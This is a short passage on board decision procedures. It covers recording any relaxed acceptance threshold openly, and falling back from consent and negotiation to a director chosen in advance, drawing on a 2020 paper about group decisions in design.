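Whoever relaxes a threshold should do so openly, in a record that gives their name, the old and new limits, the reason, and the date the old limit returns. Otherwise a stakeholder under pressure can start accepting plans it used to reject, and the board will not know that this is why the search succeeded.

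The last resort is to let a named person decide. *A Formalization of Group Decision Making in Multi-viewpoints Design* (2020), a paper on engineering design, describes five ways for a group to decide: delegating, taking advice, deciding by majority, consenting together and negotiating together. A board could seek consent for two weeks, negotiate for another two and then delegate the decision to one director. It should choose that director before the search begins, because the choice affects how everyone answers. If a chief executive known to favor release will decide, stakeholders who want a release can reject every compromise and wait. Both sides have more reason to agree if nobody can predict what the director will decide.
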